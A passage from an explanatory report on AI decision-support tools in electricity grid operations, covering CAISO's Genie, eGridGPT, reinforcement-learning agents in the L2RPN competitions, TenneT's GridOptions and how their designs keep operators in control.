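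*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that Genie is now in daily use at CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. Khuhro is an OATI executive writing about a panel that OATI convened, although a CAISO employee presented the results there.

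The eight minutes do not replace the 40 hours, because people still review the requests afterwards. CAISO chose staff time as its first measure of success, but Khuhro gives no figure for review time since the tool was introduced. Genie could save at most 40 hours a day, or five eight-hour shifts.

The number of faulty requests the tool misses matters more for reliability, and Khuhro doesn't give that figure either. Suppose 20 of 500 requests contain a mistake and Genie flags 18 of them. Reviewers can still find the other two if they check every request carefully, but may miss them if they concentrate on the flagged requests to save time. When someone asked the panel about missed events, part of the answer was that people provide a second line of defence, which is true only if they keep checking unflagged requests. CAISO could measure this by adding requests with known mistakes to the nightly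 batch.

### eGridGPT and its simulation

A more ambitious design, eGridGPT, would suggest what operators should do. It comes from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe a workflow of 11 steps, which come down to six:

1. An operator asks a question, such as how to relieve an overloaded line. The system also receives live measurements and the results of state estimation and contingency analysis.
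2. The language model interprets the question and drafts possible actions, which the operator does not see yet.
3. A digital twin, here a simulation of the grid that uses current data, calculates the effect of each action. Only the most viable ones go forward.
4. The operator assesses them and can add a complication, such as the failure of a communication link.
5. The simulation runs again, and a second filter removes actions that could cause a major disruption.
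6. The operator reviews what is left and makes the decision.

The simulation is included because a language model produces text that is likely to follow from its input and training data. This can work well for finding a procedure among thousands of pages, but the model does not calculate how power will flow. Its training data are also out of date, so a suggestion that was right last month may no longer be.

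Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 250 MW, bring 450 MW into a city, and a repair crew needs one switched off. A language model finds a log entry from last year, when operators did this safely, and suggests doing it again. If all three lines are in service, switching one off leaves 225 MW on each of the other two. But today one line is already out, so switching off another would put all 450 MW on the last one. The model's suggestion would read the same in both cases, whereas a calculation with today's line status would show the overload.

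The simulation must also apply the N-1 rule to each proposed action. Switching off one of the three lines would fail that test even if all three were in service at the start, because the failure of a second line would put all 450 MW on the third.

This check depends on accurate data. If a digital twin had a wrong line status, as MISO's model did in 2003, it would test suggestions against the wrong grid configuration. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) also proposes using the twin to create training data for rare events. This is reasonable but weakens the check, because if the twin misrepresents some equipment, the language model can learn the error and the same twin will not catch it. Testing against recorded events or a separately built simulator would help.

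The first eGridGPT report contains one preliminary result, on a clerical task. Real-time and planning models often use different names for the same equipment, and matching them takes engineers weeks. A language model matched the names within a minute, and a simulation based on those matches closely reproduced the power flow and frequency from the real-time model. This is useful, but it does not test how well the language model advises operators.

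*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, December 2025) still listed full automation of the digital twin with eGridGPT as a next step. The laboratory has also built SEA-IT, which uses a language model to interpret floods of alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows the SEA-IT dashboard and names as an obstacle the lack of training data caused by confidentiality agreements that protect grid data.

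### PNNL's work with Amazon

Kroposki states that NERC's cybersecurity rules currently do not allow cloud services, so the laboratory runs its models on local computers. However, Khuhro reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has pointed to demonstrated ways to build compliant cloud applications for control rooms.

In 2026 PNNL announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services. According to AZoM, they will test AI tools in PNNL's operations centre, using a secure combination of local and cloud computing. Possible uses include deciding where to shut off power during wildfires and keeping it on during hurricanes. The announcement includes no test results.

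The partners want to try neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned models with explicit knowledge, in this case of physics. For example, the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. State estimators already use this rule, and a neuro-symbolic program can reject or correct any learned estimate that breaks it. But a decision can obey every physical law and still be bad, such as cutting power to a hospital when cutting it to a warehouse would be enough. Engineers would also have to add rules for priorities.

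PNNL has also described agents that send their calculations to conventional power-flow software and rerun the contingency analysis for a recommended action. This design is closer to eGridGPT, since a separate program does the physics calculations.

PNNL's Todd Hay argues that operators need automated tools because data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds. A person could not act on advice that quickly, so conventional automatic equipment has to respond first. An advisory tool can help staff prepare for such changes or recover from them.

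### Which tools can send commands?

| Tool | Stage | Source of the results | Can it write to a control system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's demand forecasts | Daily use | ERCOT | They send no commands, but scheduling depends on them |
| ERCOT's battery and flexible-load forecasts | Daily use | ERCOT | No, results go to files, a database and an internal website |
| PJM's chatbot | Pilot in 2024 | PJM | No, it searches documents |
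| CAISO's Genie | Daily use, according to OATI | CAISO, through OATI | OATI describes no such access, and reviewers keep final authority |
| eGridGPT | Laboratory demonstration | Its developers | No, it cannot carry out its own suggestions |
| PNNL's tools with Amazon | Planned tests | None yet | The announcement describes decision support, not control |

A tool without write access can still affect the grid. A 3,000 MW error in ERCOT's demand forecast can change which power stations start, even though the forecast sends them no commands. An answer from a chatbot or Genie affects the grid only if a person acts on it.

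A small change to the interface could also give the tool write access. In Kroposki's illustration of SEA-IT, the tool asks the operator yes-or-no questions, including whether to change the output of generators under automatic generation control. If "yes" only records approval, the operator still has to enter the command elsewhere and has another chance to notice a mistake. That chance is lost if "yes" sends the command, because a single keystroke then carries out the language model's suggestion.

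## Learning to Run a Power Network: AI agents tested in simulation

As far as their developers report, the North American tools send no commands to the grid. Since 2019, researchers have been training programs that choose and carry out switching actions by themselves, but only on simulated grids. Much of this work comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French system operator RTE began. The programs can keep a small simulated grid running for weeks. But a much simpler program, which tries every available action in the simulator and picks the best one, often does as well or better.

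### Splitting a substation to relieve a line

Suppose a wind farm producing 180 MW and a gas plant producing 150 MW connect to the same substation, and two lines run from there to a city. Each line can carry 200 MW. Line 2 is twice as long as line 1, so it carries half as much power. Line 1 therefore carries 220 of the 330 MW and is overloaded, while line 2 carries only 110 MW.

Lines and power stations connect to metal bars, called busbars, inside the substation. This substation has two, and a closed switch normally joins them so that they act as one. An operator can open the switch, with the wind farm and line 1 on one busbar and the gas plant and line 2 on the other. Each plant then has its own line.

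| Busbars | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 220 MW (overloaded) | 110 MW |
| Split | 180 MW | 150 MW |

The operator could instead have the gas plant produce 30 MW less and a plant in the city 30 MW more. If power from the city plant costs $50 per MWh more, this costs $1,500 an hour. Switching costs almost nothing, because it uses circuit breakers that the grid already has. Many of these can operate tens of thousands of times, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026).

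The split may not help for long. If the wind farm's output rises to 210 MW and the gas plant's falls to 60 MW, line 1 is overloaded again, whereas joined busbars would put 180 MW on line 1 and 90 MW on line 2. The split also leaves the wind farm with a single connection, so it would lose all its output if line 1 failed.

### Why there are so many options

Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the number of ways to arrange a substation with two busbars:

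2^(*n* − 1) − (2^*m* − 1)

where *n* is the number of lines, generators, loads and batteries that connect there, and *m* is that number without the lines. Each element can go on either busbar, which gives 2^*n* arrangements. Half of them are mirror images of the other half. The formula then subtracts those that leave a generator or a customer on a busbar with no line. In the example, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, which leaves five arrangements, including the normal one. A substation with 16 elements, four of them generators or loads, has 32,753.

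A standard test grid with 14 substations offers 178 such actions, one with 36 substations about 67,000, and one with 118 about 73,000. Most of these actions are at the largest substations, since each extra element roughly doubles the count. Actions can also be combined, so even the grid with 14 substations has about 390 billion possible topologies, as de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*. An optimisation model that includes them all is usually too slow for real-time use.

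Reinforcement learning suits problems in which each decision affects the next. A program, the agent, observes the grid, acts and receives a reward *r*, and it gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that links observations to actions) to increase the expected value of

Σ *γᵗ* × *rₜ*

where *t* counts the time steps and *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward a day ahead counts for about 6% of an immediate one.

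### The rules of the competition

RTE started the competitions to interest machine-learning researchers and power engineers in running a grid securely and cheaply, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). RTE also publishes the simulator, Grid2Op, as open-source software.

At every five-minute step, the agent receives the demand, the output of each generator, the flow on each line and the current arrangement of each substation. By default it may then rearrange one substation and switch one line. Later editions also let it change the output of generators and use batteries. After a switching action, the agent has to wait some steps before it can use the same equipment again.

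A line that stays above its limit for more than a few steps disconnects, and its power moves to the remaining lines. The run ends when any generator or customer loses its connection to the grid. Grid2Op handles voltage and the balance between supply and demand, so the agent mainly has to prevent overloads.

The scoring scale that RTE and its partners introduced in 2020 runs from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, and keeping the grid running to the end scores 80. The last 20 points are for reducing energy losses.

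### Who won, and how

| Competition | Grid | Difficulty added | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations | None | Two winners, both with reinforcement learning |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations | Planned maintenance | An agent that learned which topology to aim for |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 substations | An opponent that disconnects lines (smaller grid), more renewables (larger grid) | A neural network that proposed actions and a simulation that chose among them |
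| 2021 | 36 substations | Alarms to a human operator | The same idea, with fallback plans for emergencies |
| 2022 | 118 substations | Batteries and very little fossil fuel | Search through future moves, plus an optimiser for generators |
| 2023 | 118 substations | Same task as 2022 | A learned agent, plus an optimiser for generators |

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), written by the organisers after the 2019 round, concluded that such agents were feasible but far from optimal. In the 2020 contest with an opponent, the second-placed team scored 46.89, and a later, improved version of its agent scored 49.12. Both did much better than doing nothing but fell well short of the 80 points awarded for keeping the grid running throughout.

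Learning was only one part of these agents, and some successful entries did not use it. The runner-up in 2021 ran the grid by simulating 208 actions whenever a line was in danger and choosing the best. In 2022, the second- and third-place agents used no learning. The second-place team had tried reinforcement learning, but it did not improve their results.

The 2022 winner, from the Austrian company enliteAI, adapted AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for a program that only changed generator output. The agent also cut the cost of those changes by 60%. The company expects smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would avoid switching that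 achieves little. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) returns to the AlphaZero approach.

### What newer tests show

Van der Sar and colleagues compared several agents on the grid with 14 substations in four-week scenarios. The basic learned agent uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common learning method in this field. The greedy agent does not learn. Instead, whenever a line nears its limit, it simulates every permitted action one step ahead and takes the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the most spare capacity.

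| Agent | Average time survived, no opponent | Average time survived, with opponent | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| PPO | 87.3% | 5.7% | about 2 milliseconds |
| PPO with the best settings combined | 96.9% | 8.6% | 3 to 4 milliseconds |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% | about 370 milliseconds |

No agent finished any scenario against the opponent, and 9% of four weeks is about two and a half days. The opponent may be unreasonably strong, since other researchers found that losing certain lines makes this small grid almost impossible to run.

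The greedy agent's slowness hardly matters here, because it takes a third of a second to make a decision and decisions are five minutes apart. Speed becomes important on larger grids, or when the agent must check each action against many possible failures. On the largest grid, testing all 73,000 actions against the loss of each of the 186 lines would take about 13.6 million calculations for one decision.

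In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) try to narrow the search. A neural network predicts the highest line loading that each action would cause. On the largest grid, the agent keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predicted loadings and chooses among them using a score that combines its learned preference with the predicted risk.

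| Grid | PPO | Dogoulis and Cordy's agent | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 steps | 2,017 steps | 2,017 steps (greedy) |
| 118 substations | 113 steps | 435 steps | 718 steps (2023 winner, switching only) |

A full run is 2,017 steps, or seven days. On the largest grid, the new agent lasted a day and a half and the adapted 2023 winner lasted two and a half days. The winner took about 2.5 times as long per step, however. On the grid with 36 substations, the new agent earned 94.6% of the greedy agent's reward in about 1/200 of the time. Dogoulis and Cordy used only five test runs per grid, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. On the largest grid, their agent could make only one change per step, although the rules allow several.

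### An agent that has to ask for help

In the 2021 competition, an agent could raise an alarm when it expected to fail. It gained points if it had warned of a blackout in good time and lost points if it had not. The organisers divided the grid into three areas, and an alarm for the correct area earned more.

An agent that raised the alarm at every step would never miss a blackout, but people would ignore it. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) therefore gives each agent an "attention budget". Each alarm uses 1 point, and the budget recovers by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. In the long run, the agent can call on a person about three times every two days. Alarms in the last 10 minutes before a blackout don't count, because an operator would have no time to study the problem.

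The teams used different methods to decide when to raise an alarm. The winning team's agent raised one when none of its own remedies removed an overload. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a neural network. The third-place team used a search through future moves, which can reveal trouble several steps ahead. The same search method later won the 2022 competition.

Under this form of oversight, an operator who gets an alarm every 16 hours has a reason to take it seriously, while one who has to approve every proposal, with dozens of switching actions a day, may stop checking them. The competition also measured whether an agent's failures come with a warning, which an ordinary score leaves out. A system operator could use the same test before letting a tool act under supervision.

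No person took part in these simulations, so the score measures whether a warning came in time, but not whether an operator could have used it. Ten minutes is short compared with the roughly one hour FirstEnergy's operators had in 2003. The operator might also have to take over a grid in an unfamiliar arrangement. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests, the greedy agent at one point had seven of the 14 substations away from their normal arrangement. And if an agent fails to recognise a danger, it raises no alarm, so operators would still need their own monitoring.

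### Turning a neural network into readable rules

A neural network's policy consists of many thousands of numbers, which an operator can't usefully read. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* describes an attempt to replace such a policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. This is called policy distillation. The researchers trained a PPO agent on the grid with 14 substations and recorded what it did whenever a line was above 85% of its limit. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 end points to these recorded decisions.

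The tree chose the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test cases, yet it ran the grid better than the agent it imitated:

| Controller | Completed three weeks (of 100 runs) | Average steps survived (of 6,048) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3 | 1,584 |
| PPO agent | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |

One likely reason is that the PPO agent had not finished learning and still picked some actions at random, while the tree always gives the same answer in the same situation. It would be useful to know how the PPO agent performs when it always takes its preferred action. The PPO agent was also weak. On the same grid, van der Sar and colleagues' basic PPO agent completed 79% of its four-week scenarios, and their greedy agent completed all of them. Their rules and test scenarios were not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the tree's gain comes partly from the weakness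 of the agent it learned from.

The tree is easier to inspect. It first checks which busbar a particular piece of equipment is on, and one end point, which rearranges substation 8, covers 89.6% of the examples. An engineer could read this rule, test it and forbid it under certain conditions, but the rule doesn't show why the action helps. The tree also depends much more on how the substations are arranged than on how heavily the lines are loaded, so it may choose badly when unfamiliar flows occur in a familiar arrangement. In one run that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

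### From a high score to a control room

The competition grids are simpler than real ones in ways that help the agents. Until recently, Grid2Op allowed only two busbars per substation, and van der Sar and colleagues knew of no study that had used more. Agents that test their actions in a simulator also have an advantage that no operator has, because the simulator follows the same physics as the grid they are running. They never face an error like MISO's in 2003, when its model still listed a failed line as working.

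Most agents also don't have to obey the N-1 rule. An agent can keep a good score while the grid is one failure away from a blackout, as long as that failure doesn't happen. The opponent makes this riskier, but it attacks only certain lines. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests without an opponent, one of the most effective changes was to have the agent wait to act until a line reached 99% of its limit instead of 95%, which raised the average survival time from 87% to 97%. A real operator could not wait that long, since losing another line might immediately overload the first one.

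De Mol and colleagues, two of whom work for the Dutch-German system operator TenneT, reduced the 178 actions on the small grid to 73 that are safer if a line fails. Each busbar in use must keep at least two lines, which would rule out the split in the example above. With this restriction, the greedy agent still completed 98% of the scenarios that had no opponent, and it took a little over half as long per decision. But the restriction only ensures that no part of the grid is cut off when a line fails, and the remaining lines could still be overloaded.

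Agents can also perform poorly in unexpected conditions. Fuxjäger and colleagues had their agent plan switching actions for one wind forecast and then changed the wind. In two tests they raised or lowered all wind output by 10%, and in two others they raised it by 25% in the east or west and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with what they call "potentially disastrous overflows". An average score would hide those cases, so operators would need to test each plan against several forecasts before using it.

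They also need a plan that they can understand and change. Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest using their agent for advice, either in real time or the day before, and they let the operator set how strongly it prefers switching over changing the output of generators. They tested this on about 245 simulated days with congestion:

| Preference for switching | Congestion left | Switching, compared with using only switching | Generator changes, compared with using only those |
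|---|---|---|---|
| None (generators only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| Low | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| Medium | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| High | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| Total (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The medium setting avoids about 80% of the generator changes with a little over half of the switching. Staff who want to keep the grid close to its normal arrangement may prefer the low setting and accept more generator changes. They also have hours to question a plan made the day before, but may have only minutes to question one proposed during an emergency. Fuxjäger and colleagues still see "a long way to a real control room". TenneT's GridOptions tool takes a similar approach on a real grid, offering operators several plans to choose from.

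## TenneT's GridOptions: several plans and a human choice

Operators at TenneT already use GridOptions to plan against congestion. Each evening it shows them a list of switching plans for the next day, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and the operators make the choice and do the switching. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which finds its plans by search and optimisation and contains no learned model. Its developers call it AI, but they mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

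### A crowded grid in the north

TenneT started with a part of its 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands, where land is cheap and developers want to connect many solar parks. The lines there have little spare capacity, and operators have few ways to change what power stations produce. Elsewhere in the country, too, congestion has led TenneT to refuse new connections and postpone maintenance.

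TenneT first tried reinforcement learning in this area. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) considered seven substations. There are about 200 ways to rearrange one of them and 600,000 ways to rearrange three. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all 600,000 for every hour of one day would take more than five months. On one simulated day with much more solar power, a simple learned agent removed all the overloads by rearranging two or three substations, while a greedy program only reduced them. One day is little evidence, and for GridOptions the developers chose exhaustive calculation with a much faster method.

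### From the forecast to possible plans

Each evening, TenneT checks whether the grid is likely to stay within its limits the next day. GridOptions uses the grid model and the power forecasts from this check. It covers nine substations and is limited to arrangements with at most three open busbar couplers, the switches that join a substation's busbars. Each busbar must keep at least two connections to the rest of the grid, and no single failure may cut off part of the grid.

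For each remaining arrangement and each time step, the program calculates the flow on every line, both with the grid intact and after each possible failure. It uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses and differences in voltage level, so the equations become linear. The effect of a failure is then a simple sum:

new flow on line A = old flow on A + *k* × old flow on B

where *k* is the share of line B's flow that moves to line A when B fails. If A carries 70 MW, B carries 50 MW and *k* is 0.4, A carries 90 MW after the failure. The program doesn't have to solve the whole grid again. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by the British system operator, puts the usual error of this approximation at 1 to 2%, but says it can reach about 25%.

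The program next selects arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours, until every hour has enough of them to choose from. The developers call this step "Tetris selection" because it fills the day with long-lasting pieces. A plan then specifies one arrangement for each time step of the day. The program judges plans by five objectives:

- low line loading with the grid intact;
- low line loading after any single failure;
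- few times of day at which operators have to switch;
- few open busbar couplers;
- little switching at each change.

The first two concern security and the others simplicity, which matters partly because switching takes work. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis written at TenneT, Koster (2025) notes that even a routine switching action requires coordination with people on site, who could be in danger.

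The objectives conflict, so the program gives each one a weight, adds them up into a single cost and looks for the cheapest plan. It then repeats this with many other randomly chosen weights. In the following example, with invented numbers, the table gives the loading of the busiest line after the worst single failure:

| Arrangement | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 115% | 85% |
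| Substation A split | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Substations A and B split | 99% | 82% | 103% |

Suppose that no loading may exceed 100%, and that a plan's penalty is the sum of its three loadings plus *c* points for each time operators rearrange a substation during the day.

| Plan | Sum of loadings | Rearrangements | Cost if *c* = 5 | Cost if *c* = 10 | Cost if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with A and B split at midday | 247 | 4 | 267 | 287 | 327 |
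| Normal, with A split at midday | 262 | 2 | 272 | 282 | 302 |
| A split all day | 288 | 0 | 288 | 288 | 288 |

Each plan is the best of all possible plans for one of the three weights. An operator who expects a busy shift might prefer to leave A split all day, while one who worries about the forecast might want the extra margin at midday.

A real day has far too many possible sequences to list, so the program treats each arrangement at each time step as a point on a map and each change as a road with a penalty. It then finds the routes with the lowest total penalty using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. It also adds every arrangement that would work unchanged for the whole day.

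### Good plans that differ from one another

This search produces more plans than anyone could read, and many are nearly identical, such as the same split an hour earlier or later. If the program kept only the 20 cheapest, they might all be versions of one idea. An operator who then learned that a repair crew was working at the substation they all used would have no usable plan.

Quality-diversity optimisation deals with this by looking for the best solution of each kind. The designer chooses the features that define a kind, the program groups the candidates by those features, and candidates compete only within their own group. A plan that splits substation C can then stay on the list even if ten plans that split A have a lower cost.

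GridOptions groups plans by the substations they rearrange. From each group, it takes the best plan for each objective, the best on average and a few with the fewest switching times. This usually produces four or five groups and leaves about 20 to 30 plans. This is a simple form of the method because the program enforces variety only after the search, so grouping can't restore a kind of plan that Tetris selection has already discarded.

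PowerFactory, the commercial simulation program that TenneT uses in daily operations, then recalculates the remaining plans with the full AC equations, again for the intact grid and for each failure. This catches plans that looked safe only because of the approximation, but it can't recover a good plan that the approximation wrongly ruled out.

### What the operator sees

The operator first sees the default plan, in which all busbar couplers stay closed. A row of figures shows the highest loading at each time step, with and without a failure, along with the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. If the default plan shows overloads, the operator adds other plans to the table, opens the detailed results for a promising one and looks at a diagram of the switches to move. The screen also marks equipment that nobody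 can switch remotely. In one published example, the default plan would break the N-1 rule for many hours, while a plan that changes two substations in the morning leaves an overload at only one time step.

For the first deployment, Viebahn and colleagues gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans. Each evening, the software only calculates how these plans would perform the next day. A full search for new plans could keep operators waiting too long, and they would have to study each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The developers therefore run the search separately on past days, discuss new plans with the operators and update the list less often, for example once a month.

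Operators can therefore learn the plans at times when they have no decision to make. But an unusual day may need a plan that is not on the list. Computing time may become less of an obstacle. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform has made TenneT's standard security calculations at least ten times faster. If GridOptions could use that platform, it might be able to search more often, but operators would still need time to understand the results.

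### How much do the plans help?

According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20% compared with taking no topological action. A line at 115% of its limit would drop to between 92% and 103.5%, so the reduction would not always bring the line within its limit. They do not say how many days or lines this range covers. They also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider, but publish no figures for that comparison and leave an analysis of many congested days to a later article. The claim that GridOptions finds better plans than experienced operators is therefore plausible but unproven.

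These results also come from calculations on forecasts, which the developers say are usually flawed. They suggest recalculating the plans afterwards with measured data, which would take little effort and show how often a plan that looked safe in the evening was still safe the next day.

Operators may refuse to use a plan even if it holds up in the calculations. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, a study involving TenneT and the grid company Elia Group, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed grid arrangements to an operator and asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the optimisation, so operators see fewer plans they would reject.

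### Evidence for and against each plan

The design follows computer scientist Tim Miller's idea of Evaluative AI. As Koster summarises it, people who get a recommendation with an explanation often ignore the explanation or trust it blindly. Miller proposes that a tool instead present evidence for and against several options and leave the judgement to the person. In GridOptions, the evidence for a plan might be that it removes an overload at noon, and the evidence against it that it requires three couplers to stay open all day.

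The designers expect that offering several plans without recommending one will reduce both blind acceptance (a form of automation bias) and blind rejection. An operator can accept a single recommendation without looking at the figures, but has to compare several plans in some way before choosing. Blind rejection should become rarer because an operator who dislikes one plan can see what each of the others would achieve and pick one of them without giving up on the tool.

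This reasoning is sensible, but the design could still fail in practice. A hurried operator might always choose the first plan without any red cells, which is hardly different from accepting a recommendation. All the plans also depend on the same forecast and grid model, so comparing them will not reveal an error in either. The evidence covers only the objectives that the program calculates and does not show, for example, how uncertain the forecast is.

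Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, state that the design mitigates both problems. Their study tested whether operators could use the tool and what they thought of it, but it did not measure either problem. All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part, one at a time, in the control room.

| Measure | Operators tested | Score (0 to 100) |
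|---|---|---|
| Success in 11 guided tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in and acceptance of AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

Four of the eight operators completed every task without help. Two had questions only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The researchers then recorded three of the operators working freely on a few broader tasks. They had chosen two of these three for doing especially well in the guided tasks, so the usability and workload scores may be too favorable. The workload score of zero probably also reflects how easy the tasks were. The researchers acknowledge that results might differ in a stressful situation.

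The test did not include a poor suggestion from the tool, so it can't show whether operators would notice one. To find out, a test would have to plant errors and compare operators who get a list of plans with operators who get a single recommendation. It would also need plans that look odd but are correct, to see whether operators reject them without checking. TenneT has only eight users, so it would probably need participants from other system operators to get a firm answer.

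In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped checking the substation drawing because they already knew which switches a plan would move. This shortcut is reasonable when the list of plans is fixed, but it could cause mistakes if an update adds a plan that closely resembles an old one.

### What operators are missing

Koster watched eight operators over two half-shifts in a TenneT control room and spoke with four of them. The sample is small, and his mentor at the company was Jan Viebahn, lead author on the GridOptions papers, but Koster is frank in his thesis about the tools' shortcomings. Operators told him they needed better data and more frequent updates. Forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and were soon out of date. They also didn't show the cause of a predicted overload, so operators looked for it in weather reports, market prices and maintenance schedules, each in a different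 program.

In one incident, an operator saw the loading of a line rise to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. When it reached 120%, he tested two switching actions in a simulation, but neither solved the problem. Having power stations change their output would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left the grid in breach of the N-1 rule. He then arranged for two producers to reduce their output. While he waited, he found that the cause was a plant that had declared it would produce nothing but was producing 70 MW.

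GridOptions could not have prepared the operator for this, because it would have calculated every plan with the same wrong figure. A system that automatically compared forecasts with live measurements and warned operators about large differences might have helped. Koster suggests this as a task for AI.

He also concludes that operators lack a practical way to test their own plans against the forecast. They can simulate a switching action on the grid as it is now, but GridOptions only lets them view plans that others have prepared. In the interface he proposes, an operator could fix the arrangement of one substation, have the program optimise the others and repeat this until the plan is satisfactory. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar prototype, in which expert feedback guides the search. Such a feature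 could also reduce blind acceptance, since operators who have worked out their own plan can compare it with the program's.

### Three ways to share the work

TenneT takes part in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out the project's framework, which has three modes of interaction:

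| Mode | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | Gathers and combines information and may suggest options | Carries out every action |
| Joint human-AI decision-making | Observes, decides and acts alongside the person | Observes, decides and acts too, and both keep each other informed |
| Full AI-based control | Performs defined functions by itself | Combines these functions to do a task and steps in after a fault |

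They place GridOptions under full human control, which corresponds to the advisory mode in the four stages of introduction. Supervised automatic mode is closest to full AI-based control. The four stages have no equivalent of joint decision-making, in which both the operator and the AI can act. That mode needs constant communication, because an operator who doesn't know that the AI has just opened a coupler may plan the next step for an outdated grid layout.

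Leyli-abadi and colleagues give two main reasons for introducing such tools incrementally. First, operators need time to learn what the new tool can do, to develop appropriate trust in it and to stay motivated as their job changes. Before GridOptions, their software only showed them where a problem would occur, and they worked out all the remedies themselves. Second, TenneT should consider more advanced modes only after the current version has proved sufficiently reliable, robust and explainable.

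By that standard, GridOptions is not ready for the next mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that it still needs measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability, and that a comprehensive risk assessment is a necessary first step. They also suggest that the tool could alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before. But the framework does not set a level of reliability that a tool must reach before it advances to the next mode. Without a figure agreed in advance, TenneT could find it hard to tell whether a year of good performance is enough.

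### How many system operators use comparable tools

NESO interviewed nine system operators and six software vendors, and also did desk research. It counted 13 system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partially developed tools in operation for optimising the grid's topology, but found none that had fully embedded such a tool in their other control and computer systems. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. NESO also found that interfaces were underdeveloped and that only a handful of system operators were beginning to use machine learning for topology optimisation. GridOptions is therefore unusual because control-room operators helped design its screen and use it themselves.

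The savings may be large. NESO says one vendor's tool in North America has avoided $100 million in congestion costs, but does not name the tool or give the period. For Britain, NESO estimates that combining two or three switching actions, instead of the usual one, could save another 1 to 3% of balancing costs, or £75 million a year. The £75 million is 3% of the £2,506 million total for 2023/24, and 1% would be about £25 million.

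University studies suggest that topology optimisation could cut the cost of congestion by up to 50%. NESO considers a reduction that large impractical, because the calculations take too long and operators could not carry out so many switching actions at once. GridOptions allows no more than three open couplers, which sacrifices some of the potential saving but keeps the plans simple enough for an operator to understand and carry out.

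## Swissgrid: from advice to automatic activation of balancing energy

Swissgrid, the Swiss system operator, has given its tool, the Optimizer, more authority than TenneT has given GridOptions. The Optimizer forecasts how much balancing energy Switzerland will need, works out the cheapest way to supply it and places the orders itself. It began as an advisory tool in May 2024 and moved to supervised automatic mode about a year later. It appears to save money, but almost all the evidence for this comes from Swissgrid. A change in market rules in January 2026 has also made its task harder.

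### Fast reserves and cheap reserves

When Switzerland is short or long of power, Swissgrid orders power plants, batteries or large consumers to produce or consume more or less. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* describes the two products it can choose between:

| | Automatic reserve | Manual reserve |
|---|---|---|
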